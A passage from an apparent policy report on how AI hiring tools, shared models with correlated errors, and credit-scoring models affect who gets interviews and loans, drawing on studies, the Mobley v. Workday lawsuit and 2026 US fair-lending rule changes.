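Many employers rely on human review to catch a tool's mistakes. In a survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations that used AI in hiring said they did not reject applicants without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well such review works. Their 528 participants, recruited online, had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men.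 The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him.

Participants first chose without help, then with recommendations that the researchers said came from an AI system. Some recommendations were balanced. Others had a moderate bias, copied from the bias three real language models showed when matching résumés to jobs, or a severe one that recommended candidates of only one race. Since participants chose three of the four qualified men, they always chose two of one race and one of the other. The last three columns of this table, for well-paid jobs, are calculated from how often they chose two white men.

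| Recommendations | Chose two white men | White candidates selected | Other qualified candidates selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 75% | 75% | 1.0 |
| Balanced | 49% | 74% | 76% | 1.0 |
| Moderate bias towards white men | 75% | 88% | 63% | 0.71 |
| Severe bias towards white men | 90% | 95% | 55% | 0.58 |

White men received 63% of the interviews, not nearly all of them as the 90% figure might suggest. But even the moderate bias would have failed the four-fifths rule. Participants followed the recommendations about as closely when they favoured the other candidates. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor also followed some of them. For well-paid jobs, recommendations severely biased against white men made these participants about 45 percentage points less likely to choose two white men.

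Wilson and colleagues also asked some participants to take a test of unconscious racial associations before they chose. This seemed to make them about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

These results suggest that human review is a weak safeguard but that improving the tool can help, because participants tended to follow its recommendations. With balanced recommendations, they chose as evenly as they had with none, so removing the tool's bias would have removed nearly all the bias from the choice of whom to interview. The employers in Sühr's study preferred men for moving jobs, while Wilson's participants showed no clear racial preference when they chose alone. Correcting a tool can have its full effect when the people using it follow its recommendations and have no bias to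 add. Professional recruiters with more time and a stake in the result may follow it less closely.

### Results from real employers

Automated screening has had some clear successes in real firms. *Computer says 'no'* (2023), a study of how ChatGPT screens applicants, cites a 2022 field study in which Pisanelli compared a simple language model with human recruiters. Automated screening reduced the gap between women's and men's interview invitations by almost two-thirds. Because an invitation is only one step in hiring, the gap in job offers may have fallen by less.

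Jabarian and Henkel followed applicants further in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). With a recruitment firm filling customer service jobs in the Philippines, they randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those given the choice, 78% chose the AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, were 18% more likely to start work, and were 17% more likely to start and still be there after 30 days. The AI's interviews drew out more job-relevant information for the recruiters to use.

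This is strong evidence that changing one step can improve the result of the whole chain, because the assignment was random and the researchers measured jobs instead of scores. But the study compared AI with people, so it doesn't show what a more accurate AI would add. It also began after people had applied and covered only one type of job.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main American lawsuit over AI hiring tools is about who is responsible for the chain. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, alleging that its recommendation system discriminated by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs over 40 say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were almost always rejected, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). The order let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim,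 though the plaintiffs had only a "low bar" to meet at that stage, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes.

According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge refused in June 2026 to dismiss claims under California law. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision to allow *disparate impact* claims, which concern practices that look neutral but hurt one group more than another. The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants.

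On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse that request and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that its customers choose which features to turn on and how to configure them, and that their recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored, ranked or screened most of the people who joined.

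Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected, so their accounts will look alike whether or not the software raised the rejection rate. To find out whether it did, someone would have to compare the selection rates of all older and younger applicants, including those who were hired, at both kinds of employer.

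The data Workday handed over contains no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so a flawed feature could count against the same applicant at many of them. Nobody has yet shown in court whether this has happened. The judge will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

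## When many organisations use models that fail on the same people

If a tool such as Workday's did count against the same applicants at many employers, a test at one employer could not reveal it. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three firms and ten good candidates. Each firm wrongly rejects two of the ten, so each has a false negative rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two people, those two cannot get a job at any of the firms. If no two firms reject the same person, six people are rejected once each, but all ten can still get a job at two or more firms.

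A person suffers a *systemic failure* when every available model or organisation gets them wrong. Toups and colleagues find such people with a *failure matrix*, a table with a row for each person and a column for each model. A cell contains 1 if the model got that person wrong and 0 if it got them right, so a row of all 1s is a systemic failure. The average of a column is that model's error rate, which is what ordinary tests measure.

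Some rows like that would occur by chance. If three models with error rates *e*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>2</sub> and *e*<sub>3</sub> made their mistakes independently, then

expected systemic failure rate = *e*<sub>1</sub> × *e*<sub>2</sub> × *e*<sub>3</sub>

For the three firms, the expected rate is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, compared with 20% when they all reject the same pair. A rate above the expected one shows that the errors tend to fall on the same people, but it doesn't show why.

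### Commercial models from 2020 to 2022

Toups and colleagues applied this method to services sold by Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies, using records of their performance on eleven standard datasets in each of three years. They studied three services for each of three tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative, recognising the emotion in a face, and recognising a spoken command. On every dataset, all three services failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The expected rates below are calculated from the formula.

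| Dataset | Task | Error rates of the three services | Expected systemic failures | Observed systemic failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAIMAI | Text | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| FER+ | Faces | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| DIGIT | Speech | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |

The researchers then examined every case in which a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. On average, 27% of the errors the service could have corrected were on items that both of its rivals also got wrong. Only 10% of the errors it did correct were on such items, so most corrections were on items that at least one rival already got right. By these averages, a service was about 30% as likely to correct an error that both rivals shared as one that at least one rival had avoided.

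Amazon's service is the clearest example. Its error rate on WAIMAI, a set of 12,000 texts, fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021. Toups and colleagues report that none of its 303 improvements were on texts that both Baidu and Google had got wrong. The 303 appears to be a net figure, because Amazon's service corrected 78 such texts but began to fail on 78 others, so the number of systemic failures did not change.

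The study tested an earlier generation of software, and it used test items rather than decisions that affect people's lives. Misreading a restaurant review harms nobody, and the datasets included no one applying for a job or a loan. The study measured the component's improvement well, but it used a stand-in for the outcome.

Some items may also be hard for any model. Ten people had labelled each photo in FER+, and the services failed together more often on photos that the people disagreed about. But the services also failed together on some photos with an obvious answer. The researchers also tested two AI models on 656 photos of skin lesions, using biopsy results as the truth. On photos that two dermatologists both diagnosed correctly, the models failed together no more often than expected by chance. The excess joint failures were on photos that the doctors also found difficult, and the doctors'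 mistakes overlapped even more than the models' did. Difficulty did not account for all of the models' joint failures, however. Their joint failure rate was 8.2 percentage points above the expected rate on the darkest skin and slightly below it on the lightest, while the doctors showed no significant difference by skin tone.

Difficulty alone could explain the results on the eleven datasets only if about a quarter of the items were some 3.5 times as hard as the average. Toups and colleagues call this extreme, but gaps of that size do occur. In NIST's tests, the system that did best on mug shots missed matches about 17 times as often on kiosk photos. A person whom every model fails is no better off because the case was hard, but the cause affects the remedy. Another vendor may help if the models fail someone because they share training data, but will do little if the person's photo is blurred.

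### Do better language models make more similar mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in several hundred language models that had answered multiple-choice questions. On one set, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a harder set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

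Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A similarity of zero means that two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were also more similar to models from other developers. Goel and colleagues thought question difficulty was a minor factor, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. They warn that using one model to check another, as some companies do with AI agents, is less effective when both make the same mistakes.

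In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) dispute how much these results show, although one of them also worked on Kim's study. Their objection is about what "independent" means. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. The simple formula predicts that both will fail on four of the same questions. But suppose 20 of the questions are hard and 80 are easy, and each model fails on 60% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones. Each still gets 20 wrong, but on average they both fail on eight, even if their errors are unrelated among questions of the same difficulty. An analyst who ignores difficulty will therefore find twice as many joint failures as expected, an excess that disappears after accounting for difficulty.

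When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty on the same kinds of data, much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some pairs of models were slightly less alike than expected. But this correction can also hide a real problem, because the analyst infers which questions are hard from which ones the models get wrong, so a blind spot shared by all the models looks like a set of hard questions. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when analysed alone, and their similarity appeared only when the researchers added other companies' models to the comparison. Open models clustered by developer and model family rather than by skill at particular subjects, and the researchers concluded that some of the similarity there was real. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of shared errors, so an analyst has to justify the baseline before looking at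 the result.

Gorecki and Hardt compared 50 language models in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* and found that the models resembled one another, but that changing the prompt produced some variety.

A test from October 2026 suggests that newer models still share many of their mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors partly explain this gap, but the vote also counted weaker models equally. Systemic failures were rare, since at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this does little to help someone who needs legal advice and cannot tell which model is right.

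Capable models often make the same mistakes, but it is still unclear how much of this overlap goes beyond what hard questions alone would produce. Even if models' errors become more similar, fewer people may be failed by every model. Suppose two models each get 30% of cases wrong, independently, so that both fail on 9%. If their successors each get 10% wrong and share 60% of those errors, both fail on 6%. If the successors each get 20% wrong and share the same proportion of errors, both fail on 12%. Systemic failures therefore rise or fall depending on whether accuracy improves faster than errors converge, which can't be determined from one model's benchmark score.

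### When a better ranking leaves employers worse off

Sharing a model can also hurt the organisations that use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, consider two firms, each hiring one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but every buyer gets the same one. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

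The result rests on two main conditions. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The firm hiring second therefore does better with its own independent ranking than with the next name on its rival's list. The other condition is that the firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

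Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under these conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that each firm is better off buying, whatever the other does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither bought it.

An invented example shows how this can happen. There are three candidates, one strong and two equally weak. A firm's own ranking puts the strong candidate first two-thirds of the time, and the shared ranking does so 80% of the time. When either ranking doesn't put her first, it is equally likely to put her second or third.

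| This firm's ranking | Rival's ranking | Chance that this firm hires the strong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 45.8% |
| Shared | Own | 54.2% |
| Own | Shared | 40.8% |
| Shared | Shared | 45.0% |

If the rival uses its own ranking, buying the shared one raises the firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate from 45.8% to 54.2%. If the rival has bought the shared ranking, buying it too raises the chance from 40.8% to 45.0%. So both firms buy it, and both end up slightly worse off, with a 45.0% chance instead of 45.8%. The candidate's risk of going without a job also rises, from 8.3% to 10%, because neither firm hires her if the shared ranking puts her last, whereas a firm using its own ranking might have.

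The loss here is small, and both firms gain from using the shared ranking once it puts the strong candidate first more than five-sixths of the time. The theorem therefore shows that some improvements can backfire, but not that sharing an accurate model is generally harmful. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) examines how large the loss in this model can be and gives a "rather reassuring answer". Both results are mathematical and don't measure what happens at real firms.

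### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real hiring. It uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each position, a model compared an applicant's play with that of the employer's current staff to determine whether to recommend the applicant. The vendor stored the game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone at several employers.

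Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received only rejections. If the decisions had been independent, about 3% would have been rejected from all four at the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received only rejections, again more than chance would predict. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But they would have needed to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

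For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. They found that rejections matched the prediction for independent decisions, and took this as a sign that the excess at pymetrics comes from relying on one vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, so none was a poor candidate whom every employer would turn down. Real applicants differ, and even employers with nothing in common would tend to reject the same weak ones. The study also recorded rejections but not which were mistakes, and it did not compare more accurate models with less accurate ones.

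An average can hide unequal treatment. Across all positions, Black applicants passed at 90% of the rate for white applicants, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But 10.6% of the individual positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

### If the number of jobs is fixed

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the worry about exclusion is largely mistaken. Raghavan is also a co-author of the 2021 theorem. If three firms have one vacancy each and ten people apply, seven will go without a job whether the firms use one model or three. A shared model only changes which seven. Even then, an applicant rejected by one firm can be hired by another, because a firm whose first choice has taken another job moves down its list.

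Simulations by Kim and colleagues support both sides. They had language models rate real résumés and assumed that each firm would interview the top quarter. Even with 20 firms using a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, each firm had one vacancy and applicants chose among their offers. The people who found jobs got ones they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. Employers in this simulation did best with the newest models, which were more alike than a random selection but accurate enough to make up for the loss of variety.

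Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several different models can catch one another's mistakes, while a single model of similar quality cannot. They suggest combining the models into one shared ranking, which could do at least as well as using them separately, though it is unclear whether this would be practical among competing vendors. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of several similarly accurate models produces. This helps people about whom the models disagree, but not the qualified people described by Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Allocation Multiplicity*, whom every equally good model rates as risky.

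The argument from fixed vacancies is also weaker where the number of places can change. A bank, for example, has no set number of loans and can lend to everyone who scores above its threshold. If all banks used the same model, an applicant it wrongly scored too low could be refused everywhere, and their refusal might not free up a loan for anyone else.

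## Credit scoring and who gets a loan

American lenders usually start with a credit report, a record of a person's loans, payments and unpaid debts. A model turns the report into a credit score, which estimates the chance of *default*, often defined as falling at least 90 days behind on a payment within about two years. The lender uses the score and other information, such as income, to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate.

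### From predicted risk to a loan

Take a one-year loan. Let *p* be the chance of default, *L* the share of the loan that the lender loses if the borrower defaults, and *c* the lender's other costs as a share of the loan. The interest rate at which the lender breaks even is

*r* = (*c* + *p* × *L*) / (1 − *p*)

If *c* is 5% and *L* is 40%, an applicant with a 2% chance of default has to pay 5.9% interest, and one with a 10% chance has to pay 10%. If the lender never charges more than 12%, it refuses everyone whose predicted chance of default is above about 13.5%.

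A mistake in *p* can therefore affect whether a person gets a loan, what interest rate they pay and whether they default. If the estimate is too high, a reliable borrower is refused or overcharged. If it is too low, someone may get a loan they cannot repay. One of these outcomes can improve while another worsens, so a rise in approvals doesn't by itself show that people are better off.

### A more accurate model and its losers

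Suppose an old model gives each of 100 borrowers a 5% chance of default. A new model separates them into 60 with a 3% chance and 40 with an 8% chance. Both models are right on average, but the new one is more informative. By the formula above, the break-even rate falls from 7.4% to 6.4% for the 60 and rises to 8.9% for the 40. If one racial group has a larger share of its members among the 40, the gap between the groups' average rates grows, even though the model has improved and does not use race.

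Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, looked for this effect in data on US mortgages. They predicted default with a traditional statistical model and a more accurate machine-learning model. According to the Stone Centre's summary of the research, *Predictably unequal?*, the machine-learning model lowered the predicted risk for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers and about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

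That comparison uses real loans, but the interest rates in the study are simulated. The researchers put both sets of predictions into a simple model of a credit market to calculate what lenders would charge. Machine learning widened the differences in rates both between and within racial groups. The researchers attributed most of this change to the machine-learning model's greater flexibility in relating the permitted information to default, rather than to its use of that information as a proxy for race.

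The study measured how much the component improved but only simulated the outcome, because no lender switched models. A higher interest rate is also not always a harm in this report's sense, since a lender has a reason to charge more for a loan that really is riskier. Still, the study shows that greater accuracy does not necessarily narrow a gap in the cost of credit.

### Less information about some applicants

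A model can also be less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose creditworthiness in each of two groups follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a lender approves applicants whose estimated creditworthiness is above 1. If the lender knew everyone's true creditworthiness, it would approve 15.9% of each group.

In fact the lender has data that explain 80% of the variation in one group and 40% in the other. Its best estimate for an applicant with little data stays close to the average, because nothing in the file justifies a more extreme one. If the data explain a share *R*² of the variation, the estimates have a standard deviation of √*R*², so

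share approved = 1 − Φ(1 / √*R*²)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. This gives 13.2% for the first group and 5.7% for the second. The estimates are unbiased in both groups, since people with an estimate of 1 really do average 1.

| | Data explain 80% | Data explain 40% | Data explain 40%, threshold lowered to 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group approved | 13.2% | 5.7% | 13.2% |
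| Share of people truly above 1 who are approved | 64% | 23% | 42% |
| Share of approved people who are truly below 1 | 22% | 37% | 49% |

The last column shows the results if the lender lowers the second group's threshold until the approval rates match. More good applicants get loans, but about half of the people approved fall short of the original standard. Adjusting the model or the threshold changes who bears the errors but does not add the missing information.

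Poor data can raise or lower approvals, depending on how selective the lender is. If the threshold were −1, well below average, the lender would approve 86.8% of the first group and 94.3% of the second. The second group's rate would be higher because the lender would score applicants it knows little about close to the average, and so above the threshold.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found this kind of information gap in the US mortgage market. They linked credit reports for 50 million people to estimates of their income and ethnicity. To find out whether rejected applicants had been good risks, they checked whether those people later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. They measured how well a widely used credit score ranked people who defaulted below people who did not. On this measure, the score did 7% worse for minority applicants than for others, and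 9% worse for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by improving the model. They trained simple and advanced models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 pieces of information from each credit report. The gap barely changed when they trained a separate model for each group or gave the smaller group more weight.

Differences in credit files accounted for about half of the gap. The score was much less informative for people with only one or two accounts than for people with ten or more, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have so few. Past defaults and a lack of variety in the types of loan also made a file less informative. The rest of the gap was mainly among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and poorer borrowers may have less stable incomes, which would make a first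 default harder to predict. They also point out that being refused credit leaves a person with less of a record at the next application, which can perpetuate the problem.

To estimate the effect on lending, the researchers built a model of mortgage lenders and fitted it to the data. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. In a simulation that made credit scores equally precise for both groups, minority approvals rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half the gap. Nearly half the increase came from fewer rejections of people who deserved a loan. The effect was smaller for poorer applicants. The simulation assumes perfect competition among lenders and relies mainly on refinancing loans. The researchers also inferred ethnicity from names and addresses.

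### Removing medical debts from credit reports

American credit bureaus have tried to help borrowers by changing the data instead of the model. In April 2023 the three national bureaus stopped reporting unpaid medical bills below $500. Such bills are often wrong, and they may reflect bad luck more than unreliability. The change removed at least one debt from the reports of 22.8 million people, according to *Consumer Credit and the Removal of Medical Collections from Credit Reports*, by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending. In January 2025 the CFPB ordered the removal of the remaining medical debts, but a court struck down that rule six months later.

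Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports*, tested whether the 2023 change improved people's access to credit. They compared people whose largest medical debt in 2022 was just under $500 with people whose largest was just over $500. The two groups were alike in income, age and sex, and their finances had not differed before the change, so the deletion would probably explain any later difference.

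By 2024, people just below the cutoff had 61% fewer medical debts on their credit reports than people just above it. But the researchers detected no difference in how much the two groups borrowed, how many accounts they opened, how much of their credit limits they used or how often they fell behind. They also detected none in payday borrowing, and the results were similar in 2025. The estimates rule out an average increase of more than 5% in total borrowing, but not an increase of up to 18% in new accounts.

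Those limits apply to everyone near the cutoff. Because many debts just above $500 had disappeared by 2024 anyway, the deletion removed an average of only 0.3 debts per person. The limits on the effect of each debt removed would be roughly three times as wide, so some people could still have benefited modestly.

To explain the result, Duarte and colleagues tested whether medical debts help predict default. They trained models on the records of over two million people, with and without this information. The model that included all medical debts identified 45.4% of all defaulters, and about 73.5% of the people it predicted would default did so. Leaving out the small medical debts changed these figures by 0.2 percentage points or less, about as much as leaving out a column of random numbers. Leaving out all medical debts also made a negligible difference. Medical debt predicts default on its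 own, but most of that connection disappears once the model includes the rest of the credit report.

This is consistent with the lack of an effect on lending, although banks don't use the researchers' model. The study found no robust benefit even among people whose only debts in collection were medical. That is evidence against another possible explanation, which is that people with medical debts often have other unpaid debts that lenders could still see.

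Earlier research had suggested larger gains. The CFPB studied medical debts that disappeared from credit reports between 2012 and 2020 and found that credit scores rose an average of 25 points in the first quarter afterward. Scoring models at the time often counted medical debts with other unpaid debts, so deleting one could raise a score automatically. The CFPB also compared scores before and after the debts disappeared, so its figures may include the effects of other improvements in people's finances. The score that Duarte and colleagues used had stopped counting medical debts three months before the deletion, so it could not rise automatically. Their results on borrowing and new accounts are better evidence because they measure access to credit more directly than a score does.

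*The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* explains that deleting records that do predict default may help people whose defaults are deleted at the expense of people who never defaulted, because lenders can no longer tell the two groups apart.

### Lenders that use more data

If the problem is that lenders have too little information about applicants, adding information may do more good than removing it. In *Invisible Primes* (2022), Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael studied an online lender whose model used information beyond the standard credit report. They compared its decisions with those a traditional model would have made about the same applicants. The traditional model would have rejected more of them and charged higher rates to many of those it approved. The people who benefited most from the lender's model had low scores and short credit histories but were unlikely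 to default.

This is a clear case of a better model widening access, which fits Blattner and Nelson's diagnosis because the lender had new information about people with thin credit files. But the traditional model's decisions were hypothetical, and some applicants it would have rejected might have found a loan elsewhere, unless other lenders relied on the same scores.

The evidence on borrowing costs is mixed. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Bartlett, Morse and colleagues compared mortgage rates for Black, Hispanic and other borrowers. They used loans on which a government-backed body bore the risk of default, so differences in that risk could not justify different prices for otherwise equivalent loans. Black and Hispanic borrowers paid more, and on loans backed by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about the same at online lenders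 as at others. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which often go to people with smaller deposits, the gap was smaller at online lenders in several of the periods studied. Automation may have removed some human bias in those cases, but online lenders also differ from banks in their customers, costs and marketing. Even a model that predicted default perfectly would not prevent a lender from charging more to people less likely to shop around.

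### Loan officers

Staff can also change the information a model receives. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied a European bank that based its lending decisions on a computer rating but paid its loan officers according to how much they lent. Officers could not override the rating directly, so when an application fell short, they often entered it again with different information until it passed. Loans that had needed more attempts defaulted more often, and some borrowers ended up with loans they could not repay. A more accurate model would not have removed the officers' reason to change the inputs.

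In the US mortgage market, loan officers receive a recommendation from an automated system but can override it. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo compared these recommendations with lenders' final decisions in their 2022 paper *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* Lenders rejected minority applicants much more often than white ones, but differences in recorded risk explained most of the gap. About one to two percentage points remained, and the researchers attributed at least some of that to risk factors missing from their data. Overrides therefore seem to have added little to the racial gap in mortgage approvals in recent years, since most of it was already present in the finances and credit records the automated systems used.

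Removing human judgement entirely could also do harm if it means losing information. In another simulation, Blattner and Nelson made lenders rely on the credit score alone, without other evidence such as income, home equity or what an officer learned from talking to the applicant. This widened the gap in wrongful rejections between disadvantaged applicants and others.

### What happens after approval

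Approval can leave a borrower worse off if they then default. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied rules that require a bank to treat two groups more equally, and asked what happens to borrowers' credit scores afterwards. In their model, a score rises when a borrower repays and falls when one defaults. The average change in a group's score is

Δμ = Σ π(*x*) × τ(*x*) × Δ(*x*)

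where π(*x*) is the share of the group with score *x*, τ(*x*) is the chance that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(*x*) is the expected change in the score of someone who gets a loan.

For example, suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If the bank earns $1 on each repaid loan and loses $4 on each default, it needs a repayment chance of at least 80% to break even. The table shows what happens as the bank lends to more people in a disadvantaged group, starting with the safest.

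| Borrowers | Chance of repaying | Expected change in each score | Total change for the group so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 85% | +41.25 | +4,125 |
| Next 100 | 70% | +7.5 | +4,875 |
| Next 100 | 50% | −37.5 | +1,125 |
| Next 100 | 40% | −60 | −4,875 |

Without a rule, the bank lends to the first 100. A rule that makes it lend to 200 costs it money but helps the group. If the rule requires 300 loans, the group's average score still rises, but by less than it would have without the rule. Liu and colleagues call this "relative harm". If the rule requires 400 loans, the average falls, which they call "active harm".

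"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" proves that two common fairness rules can each raise, lower or leave unchanged a disadvantaged group's average credit score. The first rule requires equal approval rates for the two groups, and the second requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. In some situations the first rule lowers the group's average score while the second does not. Under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers the average, because it avoids loans that are likely to fail. Fairness rules do better if the bank has underestimated how reliably the disadvantaged group repays, since more of the extra loans then go to people who can afford them.

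This is a mathematical argument about one round of lending, and it assumes that a refusal does not affect a person's score. That assumption favours caution, because someone who never gets a loan may never build a record. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulates many rounds, with more hopeful results. Requiring equal approval rates among people who would repay improved both groups' prospects. Requiring equal overall approval rates temporarily hurt the advantaged group but eventually left both better off. The outcome depended on the starting conditions, so a regulator cannot use either study to predict what a particular rule would do in a real market.

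### US rules in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the act, had included an "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Under this test, a lending policy with a disparate impact could be illegal if it had no legitimate business justification.

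In April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule removing the test, so it will no longer use statistical evidence of disparate impact to enforce the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The rule also makes it harder to bring claims that a lender discouraged people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

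Lenders still may not use race as an input or treat applicants differently because of it. But the research on mortgages shows that a model that ignores race can produce unequal results, and under the CFPB's reading, the act forbids this only if the lender intended it. The old test would not have outlawed every such model either, because accurate prediction of default is a strong business justification. It was useful partly because it gave lenders a reason to measure outcomes by group and to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

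The change may not last. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, says in its guide *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation of the act. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community development organisations sued to overturn the rule, according to their lawyers' press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second such lawsuit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The rule also does not change the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers mortgages. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under that law in 2015.

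New Jersey has adopted its own rule on disparate impact. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association argues that lenders could comply only by taking race into account, which federal law forbids.

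## Accurate predictions that officials ignore or cannot act on

Many lenders act on a credit score almost automatically. Judges, social workers and teachers usually decide for themselves what to do with a prediction. A correct prediction helps nobody if the official ignores it, or if the official acts on it but the action doesn't work. As simple bookkeeping,

people helped = people at risk whom the tool identifies × share for whom officials act on the prediction × share of those people whom the action helps

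Suppose a tool identifies 600 of 1,000 people at risk, officials act on 30% of those predictions, and the action helps 10% of the people who receive it. Then 18 people benefit. A better tool that identifies 700 people would raise that to 21. If officials acted on 60% of the old tool's predictions, or if the action worked twice as often, 36 people would benefit.

### The Public Safety Assessment trial

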